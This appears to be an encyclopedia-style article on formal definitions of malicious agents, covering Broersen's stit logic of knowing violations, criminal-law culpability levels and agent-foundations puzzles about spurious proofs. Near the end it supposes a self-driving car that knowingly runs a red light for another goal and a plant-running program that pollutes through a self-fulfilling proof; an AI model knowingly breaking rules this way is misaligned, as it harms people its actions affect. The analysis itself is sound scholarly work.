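# Formal definitions of malicious agents based on beliefs about the outcomes of actions

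## What does it mean to define malice by what an agent believes?

In logic and decision theory, an agent is a person, organisation or machine that chooses among actions and has beliefs about where each one leads. Under the belief definition of malice, an agent is malicious when it chooses an action that it believes will lead to a violation, meaning an outcome that breaks a given norm, whether or not it wants that outcome. Under the main rival, the intention definition of malice, an agent is malicious only if it acts in order to bring about the violation, either as an end or as a means to something else.

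In symbols, let V be the proposition that the norm has been broken, let [a]V mean "after action a, V holds", and let Bᵢ mean "agent i believes that". The basic schema is then:

i chooses a, and Bᵢ[a]V

Logics of action commonly use the bracket. *Reasoning About Probabilities, Actions, and Knowledge in Fuzzy Modal Logic* (2026) combines it with an operator for an agent's subjective probability, so that Prᵢ([a]V) is the probability agent i assigns to a violation after action a. Much of the argument over the belief definition is about which operator should be used in the position of Bᵢ.

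### A plant operator with three options

Suppose the operator of a chemical plant has a tank of toxic waste and a permit that forbids letting untreated waste reach the river. The operator has three options. It can dump the waste straight into the river, which is certain to violate the permit. It can discharge the waste through a channel where a second operator only rarely runs a filter, so the probability of a violation is 0.98. Or it can pay to store the waste in a tank that leaks with probability 0.01. For now, these figures are both the true probabilities and the operator's own estimates. The operator wants to save money and has no desire to harm the river.

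### The parts of the schema

The word "chooses" in the schema requires that the agent have at least two available actions. Broersen (2009), in *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of 'Mens Rea'*, describes a man who is thrown from a high building and survives by crashing into somebody, who dies. The falling man knows that he is about to hit a person, but he commits no guilty act because he has no other option.

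V is a violation constant, a proposition that is true exactly when the norm has been broken. It has to be tied to a particular norm, because if V meant that someone, somewhere, had broken some rule, it would be true in every realistic situation and every choice would count as malicious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* raises a similar worry about the opposite constant, "all obligations are met": worlds where that holds contain no theft or murder, so they give a parent no reason to lock the front door at night. Even when V is tied to one norm, it doesn't measure how serious a violation is. It is true whether someone dumps a litre of waste over the limit or enough to fill a river with dead fish. V is also true when the norm is a bad one, so someone who knowingly breaks an unjust curfew satisfies the schema.

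Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, uses possible situations to represent what an agent knows or believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the example of Zoe, who can hear the yard but cannot see it. The hen always clucks and the dog never barks. If there is a hen in the yard and no dog, Zoe cannot tell her situation from one with both animals. She knows that there is a hen, because there is one in both situations, but she does not know whether there is a dog. In general, agent i knows φ in a situation w, written Kᵢφ, if and only if φ is true in every situation that i cannot tell from w. An agent cannot tell a situation from itself, so the actual situation is always one of these, and whatever the agent knows is true.

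The plant operator cannot see whether the filter is running. It knows that dumping will lead to a violation, because dumping does so whether the filter is on or off. Discharging through the channel leads to a violation only if the filter is off, so the operator does not know that a violation will follow. This would be true even if the filter ran only one day in a thousand.

Belief works the same way, except that the actual situation may be missing from the list. For example, an operator that has misread a label may be sure that a tank of clean water holds toxic waste. It dumps the tank, believing that this breaks the permit, but no violation occurs. This operator is malicious if the schema uses B, but not if it uses K.

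In a probabilistic model, Prᵢ([a]V) is the total weight that agent i gives to the situations in which action a leads to V. Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque built a model of this kind in *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, for agents whose sensors and actions are both prone to error. "Believes" can then mean certain belief, which is probability 1 and can still be mistaken, or threshold belief, which is probability of at least some fixed number t below 1, such as 0.95. Dumping is malicious on both readings, discharging through the channel, at 0.98, is malicious only on the threshold reading, and storage is malicious on neither.

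### Causing, foreseeing and wanting

People who call someone malicious usually mean that the person caused harm, foresaw it and wanted it. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), an experimental study of how people blame humans, corporations and AI systems, separates the harmful act from the agent's mental state, which has an epistemic component (the agent knew the harm would happen) and a conative component (the agent wanted it to). The clearest cases of a guilty mind have both. The belief definition requires only the epistemic component. That sounds odd in everyday usage, but English criminal law adopted something similar decades ago.

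In *Regina v. Cunningham* (1957), the Court of Criminal Appeal held that "maliciously" in a statute "postulates foresight of consequence" and does not require ill will towards the victim. Cunningham had torn a gas meter off the wall of an empty house to steal the money in it, and had not turned off the gas. Gas seeped through the cellar wall and partly asphyxiated Sarah Wade, who was asleep next door. The statute punished anyone who "unlawfully and maliciously" caused another person to take a noxious thing. The trial judge told the jury that malicious meant wicked, and they convicted him. The appeal court quashed the conviction because, although Cunningham had plainly caused the harm and done something wicked, the jury had not been asked to decide whether he foresaw that the gas might injure someone.

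In *R v Savage* (1991), the House of Lords confirmed that the test is what the defendant actually foresaw, not what he should have foreseen. It also held that foreseeing some minor physical harm is enough, even if the injury turns out to be grave. The schema is stricter than the law here, because the agent's belief must be about V itself, not a lesser form of it.

Causing, foreseeing and wanting can come apart in other ways:

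- A train passenger who does not know that he carries a deadly disease infects the person beside him. The example is Broersen's. The passenger causes the harm without foreseeing or wanting it, and neither definition makes him malicious.
- A man puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He has no wish to kill the passengers but knows that they are virtually certain to die if it explodes. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, takes this case from the Law Commission, the body that advises on law reform in England and Wales. The bomber is malicious on the belief definition. On the intention definition he may escape, because the deaths are neither his end nor his means.
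- An assassin fires from so far away that he expects to miss, and hits. Ashton uses this one too, to show that an intended result need not be a likely one. The intention definition catches the assassin and the belief definition lets him go.

The last two cases are most of the reason why the choice between the definitions matters.

The schema does not require the agent to cause V. Ashton notes that English law has accepted since the Criminal Attempts Act 1981 that a person can intend something impossible if he thought it possible. The operator with the tank of clean water is similarly malicious even though he causes no violation. The formula [a]V also means only that V holds after a. If a factory upstream has already spilled enough to put the plant in breach of its permit, V holds after both dumping and storage, so the formula does not distinguish between them. Broersen therefore uses a stit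 operator, short for "sees to it that", which means that the agent's present choice guarantees the result whatever others do, and adds a condition that the result was not already bound to happen.

### The legal ladder

Broersen's logic is modeled on an informal ranking of guilty mental states in American criminal law. The top four levels come from the *Model Penal Code*, a template for state legislatures. According to vLex's *Model Penal Code*, the American Law Institute, a group of judges, lawyers and scholars, completed the code in 1962 after ten years and 31 drafts. New Jersey Revised Statutes' *General requirements of culpability* (2022) defines the same four levels in nearly the same words. The fifth and lowest level is strict liability, where the mental state is irrelevant.

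| Mental state | What the law asks about a result | The plant operator |
|---|---|---|
| Purposely | Causing the result is the person's conscious object | Dumps the waste in order to foul the river |
| Knowingly | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | Dumps the waste to save money, aware of what it will do |
| Recklessly | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Stores the waste behind a valve it realises may fail |
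| Negligently | The person should have been aware of such a risk | Never checks a valve that a careful operator would have checked |
| Strict liability | Nothing about the person's mind | Fouls the river through a fault that nobody could have foreseen |

Broersen reads each step down the ladder as removing an excuse. If an offence requires purpose, a defendant can plead that she had no bad intentions. If it requires only knowledge, that plea fails, but she can still plead that she did not know what she was doing. If recklessness is enough, being unsure is no excuse. The belief definition belongs on the second rung because it allows ignorance as an excuse, but not good intentions. Broersen formalises the rungs from "knowingly" down and leaves "purposely" for future research, because his logic has no operator for goals.

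The fit is not exact, because "practically certain" sounds weaker than probability 1. The *Model Penal Code* attaches no number to the phrase, so it is unclear whether an operator who uses the channel at 0.98 acts knowingly. For the existence of a fact, such as what is in the tank, awareness of "a high probability" is enough under the Code, unless the person actually believes that the fact does not exist. Lowering the threshold t brings the schema closer to recklessness, but recklessness also requires the risk to be unjustifiable, and the schema does not account for justifications. An operator who dumps the waste to prevent an explosion satisfies Bᵢ[a]V as fully as one who does it to save money.

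Someone can meet the definition of a higher level of culpability without meeting the definition of a lower one. The assassin, for example, acts purposely but is nowhere near practically certain of the result. The *Model Penal Code* has a separate rule about what prosecutors must prove, under which proof of purpose suffices wherever the law requires knowledge, and proof of knowledge suffices wherever it requires recklessness. A formal definition of "knowingly" will therefore miss some people whom the law treats as though they had acted knowingly, unless it explicitly includes them.

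Read literally, Bᵢ[a]V also differs from the law in requiring the agent to believe that a norm will have been broken. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person can normally act knowingly without knowing that the conduct is an offence. An operator who knows that waste is pouring into the river but has never heard of the permit is therefore a knowing polluter in law but not malicious under the schema. Broersen defines separate operators for agents who knowingly do the forbidden thing and for agents who also knowingly bring about the violation. Anyone who uses the belief definition has to choose between these two senses, and the second seems closer to what people mean by malice.

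The plant operator's case resembles one that American water law grades by mental state. According to the EPA's *Criminal Provisions of Water Pollution*, a first conviction for negligently discharging a pollutant without a permit, or in breach of one, carries up to one year in prison. Doing so knowingly carries up to three years, or up to fifteen if the offender also knew that the act put another person in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The text of the statute at TRAC, an archive of federal records, allows a civil action for "any violation" without mentioning state of mind. None of these discharge offences has a higher grade for polluters who wanted the river dirty, so the law grades this kind of wrong by belief rather than desire.

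### Where the definition comes from

No standard paper appears to state the schema under the name "malicious agent". The definition draws on work on knowing violation. It takes the constant V and the idea of knowingly doing something from Broersen's logic, and the operators for belief and probability from the wider literature. The law doesn't help with the name either. English courts apply "maliciously" to anyone who foresaw that harm might result, which includes people who were only reckless. The drafters of the American Model Penal Code wanted to drop such words because they "have no fixed meaning" (Open Casebook, *MPC culpability definitions*).

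Researchers who write about malicious agents tend to define "malicious" differently or leave it undefined. Leturc and Bonnet (2020) mention malicious agents in passing in *A Deliberate BIAT Logic for Modeling Manipulations*, but the concept they formally define is manipulation. In *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a malicious operator is one who deploys an AI agent to cause harm, which defines malice by intention. Researchers in cryptography and distributed computing call a party malicious if it may deviate arbitrarily from the agreed protocol, whatever it believes. For instance, *Causality and Epistemic Reasoning in Byzantine Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) calls an agent "fully byzantine", the field's term for unrestricted faults, if it is both "error-prone" and "gullible". Neither condition refers to a belief about violations.

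The closest published definition uses the term "adversarial" instead of "malicious". In *Adversarial Behavior in Multi-Agent Systems*, Rehák, Pěchouček and Tožička call an action adversarial if some alternative would have left the group much better off and the agent little or no worse off. The action is intentionally adversarial if the agent also knows this, given what it expects the others to do. The knowledge condition plays the same role as in the schema, but the condition on the agent's own loss changes which actions qualify. If storing the waste would bankrupt the plant, dumping it is not adversarial in their sense, though it is still malicious on the belief definition. The schema also leaves open when an act makes the agent itself malicious. For Rehák and colleagues, one adversarial action at any time in the past makes the agent adversarial, though they allow that one could count only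 actions within a certain period.

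## How can a logic say that an agent knowingly brings about a violation?

The schema Bᵢ[a]V doesn't specify how the action must connect to the violation or what kind of belief the agent must have. In Broersen's logic of guilty mental states, the agent's choice must guarantee the violation, and the agent must know that it does. This is written Kₐ[a xstit]V, where a now stands for the agent instead of an action.

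Broersen presented the logic in 2009 and published a corrected version in 2011. The 2009 version defined the next moment as whatever all the agents together bring about. This unintentionally meant that the future stopped branching after one step, so no agent had a choice from then on. The 2011 version fixes this by treating "next" as a basic notion. Both versions define knowingly doing something in the same way.

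### States, histories and choices

Stit logics represent time as a tree that branches towards the future. A state is a point in the tree, and a history is one complete path through it. Several histories can run through the same state because the future is open there. Broersen evaluates formulas at a pair of a state and a history. The state fixes the circumstances in which the agents choose, and the history fixes their choices and the outcome.

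Suppose the plant operator chooses among its three options in state s. At the same moment, the second operator either runs the filter or leaves it off, and the storage tank either leaks or doesn't. Each combination lies on a different history through s. V holds in the next state if the plant operator dumps, if it discharges while the filter is off, or if it stores the waste and the tank leaks.

Three symbols describe such a situation:

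- □φ means that φ is settled: it is true on every history through the present state.
- Xφ means that φ holds in the next state of the actual history.
- [a xstit]φ means that agent a's present choice guarantees φ in the next state, whatever everyone else does.

If the plant operator dumps the waste, [a xstit]V is true. If the operator discharges the waste while the filter is off, XV is true because a violation follows, but [a xstit]V is false because the same choice would have left the river clean if the second operator had run the filter. The two operators together saw to the violation, though neither did so alone. The logic can express this because a group of agents can take the place of a.

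The one-step delay departs from older stit logics, in which an action takes effect at the moment of choice. Broersen prefers the delay partly because computer scientists usually model actions this way, and partly because the older logics are undecidable for several agents, meaning that no algorithm can determine for every formula whether it is valid.

### Knowing what one is doing

Broersen lets agents be uncertain about pairs of a state and a history, whereas many logics that combine knowledge with time let them be uncertain only about which state they are in. He includes the history because the plant operator could still dump, discharge or store in state s, so it could know the state without knowing which of these it is doing. Kₐφ is true if φ is true at every pair that agent a cannot distinguish from the actual one. A plant operator that is dumping waste can distinguish the histories on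 which it dumps from those on which it stores, so it can know what it is doing.

V is true in a state where the plant has broken its permit. [a xstit]V is true if agent a's current choice leads to such a state on every history that the choice leaves open. Kₐ[a xstit]V is true if [a xstit]V holds in every situation that a cannot rule out, including the actual one.

An operator that dumps a tank it knows to be full of toxic waste meets all of these conditions. Now suppose the tank has no label and could equally well hold clean water. If it holds waste, dumping it guarantees a violation, so [a xstit]V is true. But the operator cannot rule out that the tank holds water, in which case dumping it is harmless. Kₐ[a xstit]V is therefore false, and the operator has brought about the violation unknowingly. According to Broersen, most of what people do is like this. Someone who sends an email knowingly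 sends it, but also causes many things he is not aware of.

### Three axioms about knowledge and action

Broersen proposes three axioms that relate what agents know to what they do. The axioms are part of the logic in the 2009 version but optional in the later version.

Under the principle of ignorance of concurrent choices, KₐXφ → Kₐ[a xstit]φ, an agent can know something about the next state only if its own choice guarantees it, because agents cannot know what others are choosing at the same moment. So the plant operator cannot know that discharging through the channel will lead to a violation, even if the second operator has left the filter off every day for ten years.

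Whether a violation is a knowing one therefore depends on timing. If the second operator switched the filter off an hour ago and the plant operator saw it happen, the filter is part of the present state, and the plant operator knows that discharging the waste now guarantees a violation. If the second operator is still choosing, the same discharge with the same result is not a knowing violation, even though the plant operator may be just as confident of the outcome. Broersen (2011), in *Modeling Attempt and Action Failure in Probabilistic STIT Logic*, addresses this by adding the agent's subjective probabilities about what others are choosing.

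Under **recollection of effects**, Kₐ[a xstit]φ → XKₐφ, an agent that knowingly sees to φ knows in the next state that φ holds. For example, an operator that knowingly breaks the permit will know afterwards that it has broken it. The property describes idealised agents that do not forget, and Broersen doesn't claim that it holds for all agents.

The **uniformity** axiom is ◇Kₐ[a xstit]φ → Kₐ◇[a xstit]φ. The symbol ◇ means "on some history through this state", so ◇Kₐ[a xstit]φ means that the agent could knowingly see to φ. The axiom requires that such an agent also knows that one of its available choices would guarantee φ. Without it, an agent could be able to knowingly keep the river clean while thinking it possible that none of its choices would guarantee this. Game theorists similarly require that a player have the same moves in all positions it cannot tell apart.

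The converse of the uniformity axiom does not hold. For example, an operator may face two unmarked valves, one leading to a treatment basin and the other to the river. The operator knows that opening one of them would keep the river clean but doesn't know which, so it cannot knowingly choose the safe valve. If it opens the wrong valve, it pollutes the river, but not knowingly.

### Could the agent have done otherwise?

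If an agent's choice guarantees an outcome, that outcome will happen, so the first of these axioms makes knowing that something will happen (KₐXφ) equivalent to knowingly seeing to it (Kₐ[a xstit]φ). Oddly, if the plant operator knows that the upstream factory has already put it in breach, Kₐ[a xstit]V is true even when the operator stores its own waste carefully, because all its choices "guarantee" V.

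The man thrown from a high building is in the same position. To exclude such cases, Broersen defines a deliberate form of seeing to it:

[a dxstit]φ = [a xstit]φ ∧ ¬□Xφ

The added part, ¬□Xφ, is the deliberateness condition: φ was not already bound to happen. The falling man fails it. The train passenger who unknowingly carries a deadly disease does not. He could have sat elsewhere, so the infection was not bound to happen, and his choice of seat guaranteed it. [a dxstit]φ is therefore true of him, although he has no idea what he is doing. Broersen concludes that a deliberate act requires knowledge as well as an alternative, and that the agent must also have some awareness of the alternative. He gives two ways to write this:

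- [a dxstit]′φ = Kₐ[a xstit]φ ∧ Kₐ¬□Xφ: the agent knowingly sees to φ and knows that φ was not settled.
- [a dxstit]″φ = Kₐ[a xstit]φ ∧ ¬Kₐ□Xφ: the agent knowingly sees to φ and does not know that φ was settled.

Every act that satisfies [a dxstit]′ also satisfies [a dxstit]″, but not the other way round. Suppose the plant operator has heard a rumour of a large spill upstream, can't check it, and dumps its own waste anyway. It knows the permit will be broken after it dumps. It does not know that the breach was still avoidable, because the rumour may be true, so [a dxstit]′V is false. It does not know that the breach was unavoidable either, because the rumour may be false, so [a dxstit]″V is true.

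Broersen does not choose between the two. For a definition of malice, [a dxstit]″ seems better. Under [a dxstit]′, a polluter would not count as malicious if it had the slightest doubt about whether the river was already ruined, and such doubt should not excuse it. However, [a dxstit]″V can be true of an agent that made no difference. If the rumour was correct, the plant was going to be in breach anyway. This is less of a problem for a definition based on what the agent believed than for one based on what it caused.

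### Reckless and knowing violations

Broersen uses V to define obligations. The general idea, which he takes from Anderson and Bartha, is that an agent is obliged to do something if failing to do it guarantees a violation. Let C mean that no untreated waste reaches the river. The plainest obligation to keep the river clean is:

O[a xstit]C = □(¬[a xstit]C → [a xstit]V)

The plant operator commits a violation if its choice does not guarantee a clean river. This is strict liability, because the operator's state of mind is irrelevant. The duty is also personal, so an operator that discharges waste through the channel is in breach even if the second operator happens to run the filter, because the first operator's own choice did not guarantee a clean river.

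Three further obligations bring in knowledge:

- OK[a xstit]C = □(¬Kₐ[a xstit]C → [a xstit]V). The agent commits a violation unless it knowingly keeps the river clean. Broersen labels this "recklessly".
- OK′[a xstit]C = □(Kₐ¬[a xstit]C → [a xstit]V). The agent commits a violation if it knows that its choice does not guarantee a clean river. This is "knowingly recklessly", a level that Broersen found while writing out the formulas and that has no counterpart in the legal list.
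- OK″[a xstit]C = □(Kₐ[a xstit]¬C → [a xstit]V). The agent commits a violation if it knowingly makes the river dirty. This is "knowingly".

Applied to the plant, they give different results:

| What the plant operator does | OK | OK′ | OK″ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dumps a tank that it knows holds waste | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Discharges waste through the channel | Breach | Breach | No breach |
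| Stores waste in a tank that may leak | Breach | Breach | No breach |
| Dumps an unlabelled tank | Breach | No breach | No breach |
| Stores waste in a tank that it knows cannot leak | No breach | No breach | No breach |

Until now, V was true when waste reached the river. Under OK′, V is true when the agent risks polluting the river, even if the river stays clean. Discharging waste through the channel certainly violates a rule against taking that risk, but it may not violate a rule against polluting the river. Whether Kₐ[a xstit]V is true of an agent therefore depends on which rule V stands for.

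OK″ matches the legal idea of acting knowingly quite well, except that the legal idea also covers "practically certain" results. OK matches recklessness less well. Under OK, the unwitting disease carrier is in breach because he does not know that his choice of seat is safe. In law, a reckless person consciously disregards a risk, and the carrier never thought about one. The logic cannot represent this difference because it assumes that anyone who doesn't know something knows that he doesn't know it.

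OK is also stricter than strict liability. Suppose an operator dumps an unlabelled tank that turns out to hold clean water. The operator has kept the river clean, so it satisfies O, but it violates OK because it did not do so knowingly. Broersen notes that OK[a xstit]φ implies O[a xstit]φ. This conflicts with his introduction, which ranks strict liability as the most demanding level, above recklessness.

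Another problem is that every column of the table has the same verdict for storage in a tank that leaks 1% of the time and discharge through a channel that pollutes 98% of the time. If these two and dumping are the operator's only options, it breaches OK whatever it does. V is then unavoidable, and the formula for OK becomes true with anything in place of C, including "the river gets dirty". Broersen's claim that OK never produces contradictory obligations therefore needs the extra assumption that the agent has at least one choice that does not guarantee V.

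### Closure under conjunction

Closure under conjunction is the rule that an agent who believes A and believes B also believes "A and B". In this logic, the same rule holds for knowledge and for [a xstit], so it also holds for their combination, Kₐ[a xstit]. For example, a site operator that knowingly breaks its waste permit and knowingly breaks a noise limit knowingly breaks both.

The rule holds for all three deliberate forms, [a dxstit], [a dxstit]′ and [a dxstit]″, although Broersen mistakenly states that it fails for them. Suppose an agent deliberately sees to A and deliberately sees to B. Its choice guarantees both, so it guarantees "A and B". "A and B" cannot have been settled beforehand, because then A would have been settled too. The same reasoning works inside the agent's knowledge, so the rule also holds for the other two forms. Weakening, the step from A to "A or B", does fail.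 An operator can deliberately make the river dirty, but it cannot deliberately see to it that the river is either dirty or clean.

The obligations O and OK are closed under conjunction, but OK′ and OK″ are not. Suppose the plant lies between two rivers and its operator has a duty to keep each of them clean. The operator pulls a lever that sends the waste into one of them, without knowing which. It does not knowingly pollute either river, because the waste may be going into the other, so it breaches neither duty under OK″. But it knows that it is not keeping both rivers clean, so it would breach a single duty to keep both clean. The same example works for OK′. An agent could exploit this loophole by arranging not to know which of its duties it is about to break. Whoever writes the rules can close the loophole by combining the duties into one.

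### Not knowing the rule

All the obligations above follow the legal principle that ignorance of the law is no excuse. Under OK″, an operator that knowingly pollutes the river commits a violation even if it has never heard of a permit. What it has to know is the outcome, not the rule. Broersen also defines versions in which ignorance of the rule does excuse. They differ in one place: the violation must itself be something that the agent knowingly brings about. For the level "knowingly", the definition is:

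KOK″[a xstit]C = □(Kₐ[a xstit]¬C → Kₐ[a xstit]V)

KOK and KOK′ change OK and OK′ in the same way. As before, only KOK is closed under conjunction.

Ignorance of the facts and ignorance of the permit excuse an operator in different ways. An operator that knows the permit but doesn't know that its tank holds waste has a duty but does not breach it, because it does not knowingly pollute the river. An operator that knows it is polluting the river but has never heard of the permit does not have the duty. KOK″[a xstit]C is false of it, because it could knowingly pollute the river without knowingly committing a violation. It would acquire the duty by reading the permit. Broersen observes that agents can gain obligations by learning about them. A company could therefore limit its obligations by not looking them up.

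He also rejects a combination in which an agent unknowingly fails to keep the river clean but knowingly commits a violation. That would be absurd, since nobody can knowingly break a rule by unknowingly failing to comply with it.

More recent work on AI agents draws the line between knowing and not knowing the rule in a simpler way. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, describes an agent x that does an action while knowing that it is forbidden as:

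does(x, a) ∧ knows(x, ¬may(x, a))

Here a is again an action, and may(x, a) means that the norms stored in the agent's knowledge base permit it. A self-driving car that runs a red light satisfies the formula if it has a rule against doing so but gives priority to another goal, and not if it has no rule about red lights. The formula therefore excludes violations committed in ignorance of the rule, but not those committed in ignorance of the outcome, because it mentions only the action. Sifakis also uses "knows" more loosely than Broersen, to mean only that the knowledge base contains the proposition. The proposition may be false, so an agent could "knowingly" break a rule that does not exist.

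### A formula for a malicious agent

None of Broersen's formulas defines a malicious agent. He uses "malicious" only for the highest legal level, "purposefully", which he says covers acts that are "instrumental in reaching an agent's malicious goal". This logic leaves that level out, and he addresses it in a follow-up, *Making a start with the stit logic analysis of intentional action* (2011). So in his terms, an operator that knowingly pollutes a river to save money acts knowingly but not maliciously.

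The belief definition of malice can still be put together from his parts:

a is malicious = Kₐ[a xstit]V ∧ ¬Kₐ□XV

An agent knowingly brings about a violation if it knows that its choice guarantees a violation and does not know that the violation was bound to happen anyway. This can be written as [a dxstit]″ with V as the result. The formula is a reconstruction, and Broersen neither writes it down nor calls it malice.

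The operator that dumps its waste to save money satisfies the formula. One that discharges waste through the channel does not, however unlikely the filter is to run. Nor does the operator that mistakes clean water for toxic waste. Like the basic schema, the formula also excuses an operator that has never heard of the permit. Someone who does not want to excuse that operator can move the knowledge from the violation to the outcome:

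Kₐ[a xstit]¬C ∧ ¬Kₐ□X¬C ∧ [a xstit]V

Here the agent knowingly makes the river dirty, does not know that this was inevitable, and in fact commits a violation by doing so. This formula is also a reconstruction, and it is closer to criminal law than the shorter one.

### Later versions of the definition

Later work keeps the core of Kₐ[a xstit]V but changes the conditions around it. *A Stit Logic of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2022) drops the deliberateness condition and calls an agent informationally responsible for φ if the agent knowingly sees to φ. It also adds a passive form for omissions, in which φ happens and the agent knows that its choice did not prevent φ. If the plant operator discharges waste through the channel and the filter is off, it is responsible for the pollution in this passive sense, although it did not knowingly bring the pollution about. But an operator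 that stores its waste in the tank is responsible in the same sense on the rare occasion when the tank leaks.

Ramírez Abarca (2023), in *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility*, restores the condition in a much stronger form. An agent is now informationally responsible for φ only if:

Kₐ[a]φ ∧ ◇Kₐ[a]¬φ

The symbol [a] is a stit operator without the one-step delay. The second half means that the agent could knowingly have prevented φ. Broersen's ¬□Xφ is easier to satisfy, because it requires only that some other choice might have turned out better. In the plant example, neither the channel nor the leaky tank guarantees a clean river, so the operator cannot knowingly prevent a violation. If it dumps the waste straight into the river, it is therefore not informationally responsible for the pollution, even though the best alternative had only a one per cent chance of failing. An account of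 malice that excuses the operator here can't be right. Ramírez Abarca acknowledges that his conditions lead to "leniency on blameworthy agents", and explains that he chose them because they simplify the relation between the active and passive forms.

If the permit is reworded to forbid dumping, and not just dirty water, the operator is responsible for breaking the rule because it could easily have complied by storing the waste. A definition with this condition works better for rules about conduct than for rules about results, because few agents can guarantee results.

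In his doctoral thesis, *Logics of Responsibility* (2023), Ramírez Abarca replaces the constant V with obligations that depend on how good the possible histories are. An agent "objectively ought" to see to φ if all its best available actions result in φ. It "subjectively ought" to do so if the same is true of the actions that are best given what it can and cannot tell apart. An agent knowingly violates either obligation if it knew of the obligation before choosing and knowingly sees to the opposite of φ. Knowledge of the norm is now a separate part of the definition, so someone who has never heard of the norm does not count as violating it knowingly. Under Broersen's OK″ and the *Model Penal Code*, such ignorance is normally no excuse. The leniency remains, because in this logic an agent ought to see to something only if it can.

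The thesis also contains a version with belief in place of knowledge, where belief means probability 1:

[a]φ ∧ Bₐ[a]φ ∧ Bₐ◇[a]¬φ

The agent sees to φ ([a]φ), believes that it does, and believes that it could have prevented φ. Ramírez Abarca has to require [a]φ separately because beliefs can be false, whereas knowing [a]φ would imply it. The operator that mistakes clean water for toxic waste does not meet this requirement, so it is not responsible for a violation that never happened. The belief definition of malice does not require [a]φ.

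## What is the agent supposed to believe about the link between action and violation?

An agent that satisfies Bᵢ[a]V believes something like "if I do a, there will be a violation". But "if" can stand for several different relations, and some agents are malicious under one of them and innocent under another. In terms of the agent's probabilities, there are three main candidates:

- Pr(a → V) uses the material conditional, which is false only if the agent does a and no violation follows.
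- Pr(V | a) is a conditional probability: how likely a violation is among the situations in which the agent does a.
- Pr([A=a]V) is a probability under intervention: how likely a violation is to result if something sets the agent's action, A, to a, while everything that does not depend on the action stays as it was.

Broersen's stit reading, on which the agent's choice has to guarantee V, is a fourth candidate and does not use probabilities.

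### The material conditional

The material conditional a → V is true whenever the agent does not do a. Read this way, a plant operator that is certain it will not store its waste believes both that the river will get dirty if it stores the waste and that the river will stay clean if it does. It also believes every other conditional with the same antecedent.

Much the same problem arises if the operator is only nearly certain that it won't store the waste. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.03 to storing the waste and knows that the tank leaks with probability 0.01. The conditional "store → V" is false only if the operator stores the waste and the tank holds, which has a probability of 0.03 × 0.99, or about 0.03. Pr(store → V) is therefore about 0.97. With a threshold of 0.95, the operator believes that storage leads to a violation. If it then changes its mind and stores the waste, the schema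 classifies it as malicious, even though storage was the cleanest option it had.

Polluters can also use the material conditional as an excuse. An operator determined to dump can truthfully say it believed, in this sense of "if", that a violation would also occur if it chose any alternative, and the excuse is stronger the more determined the operator was.

### The five-and-ten problem

People rarely reason like this, but programs that choose by proving things about their own actions can. The standard example comes from agent foundations, a field that studies idealised agents that are part of the world they reason about. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, imagine an agent that can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. Let A be the bill it takes and U the amount it ends up with, so that U is 5 if A is 5, and 10 if A is 10. The agent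 knows its own source code and the rule for U. It searches for proofs of statements of this form, where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10:

(A = 5 → U = x) ∧ (A = 10 → U = y)

If it finds a proof of such a statement with x greater than y, it takes the $5. If it finds none after a long search, it takes the $10.

This looks sensible, but if the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5. The culprit is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic: if one can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then one can prove P itself. Let P be the statement "(A = 5 → U = 5) ∧ (A = 10 → U = 0)". The argument then runs as follows:

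1. Suppose that P has a proof.
2. The agent finds the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, it takes the $5.
3. The first half of P is then true, because the agent has taken $5 and has $5. The second half is also true, because "A = 10" is false and a material conditional with a false first part is true.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's own proof system can carry out this reasoning.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable without any supposition.
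6. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Every step of the proof is valid, and the agent never believes anything false. It takes the $5 because it can prove that taking the $10 yields nothing, and it can prove this because it takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, and they call the general problem spurious counterfactuals. Thinking longer doesn't help the agent, because its reasoning contains no mistake.

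To adapt the example to violations, let a program run the plant with two options, dumping the waste or storing it in a tank that cannot leak. V is true exactly if the program dumps. The program looks for a proof of "(dump → V) ∧ (store → V)", meaning that both options lead to a violation. If it finds one, it dumps, because dumping is cheaper and storage seems no cleaner. Otherwise it stores. If there is such a proof, the program dumps, so V is true and so are both conditionals. By Löb's theorem, the proof exists. The program therefore pollutes the river while holding a valid proof that it had no clean option. It is malicious under the schema, because it has proved that dumping leads to a violation, but it would also have an excuse if the material conditional correctly described its alternatives.

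### Attempts to repair the proofs

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly, because their agent takes the $5 when it finds a proof and the $10 by default. An agent that looked for the shortest proofs about each action would take the $10, since it is easy to prove that taking $10 yields $10. But spurious proofs can be short too. The post *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes a world in which working out the payoff of the better action takes a long calculation. (UDT is updateless decision theory, on which agents choose the policy they would have wanted to commit to in advance.) The calculation lengthens the natural proof but not the spurious one, which can skip it. In the post's main example, a malicious proof searcher gives the agent a valid proof that makes it choose the worse action. A later post, *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof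 Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, argues against Garrabrant's conjecture that proof length could separate the real counterfactuals from the spurious ones.

Another repair is to make the agent "play chicken" with the universe. Before evaluating its options, the agent checks whether it can prove that it will not take some action, and if it can, it takes that action at once. If the proof system is sound, no such proof can exist, so the spurious conditionals that depend on one disappear. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) proves that, for a class of simple agents that know the order in which they search for proofs, only this kind of strategy guarantees the best action. Benson-Tilsen still finds it unsatisfactory because the agent deliberately undermines its own self-knowledge. The rule is even stranger for a program that runs a plant, which would dump the plant's waste if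 it ever proved that it wouldn't, so its good behaviour would depend on its being unable to prove that it will behave well.

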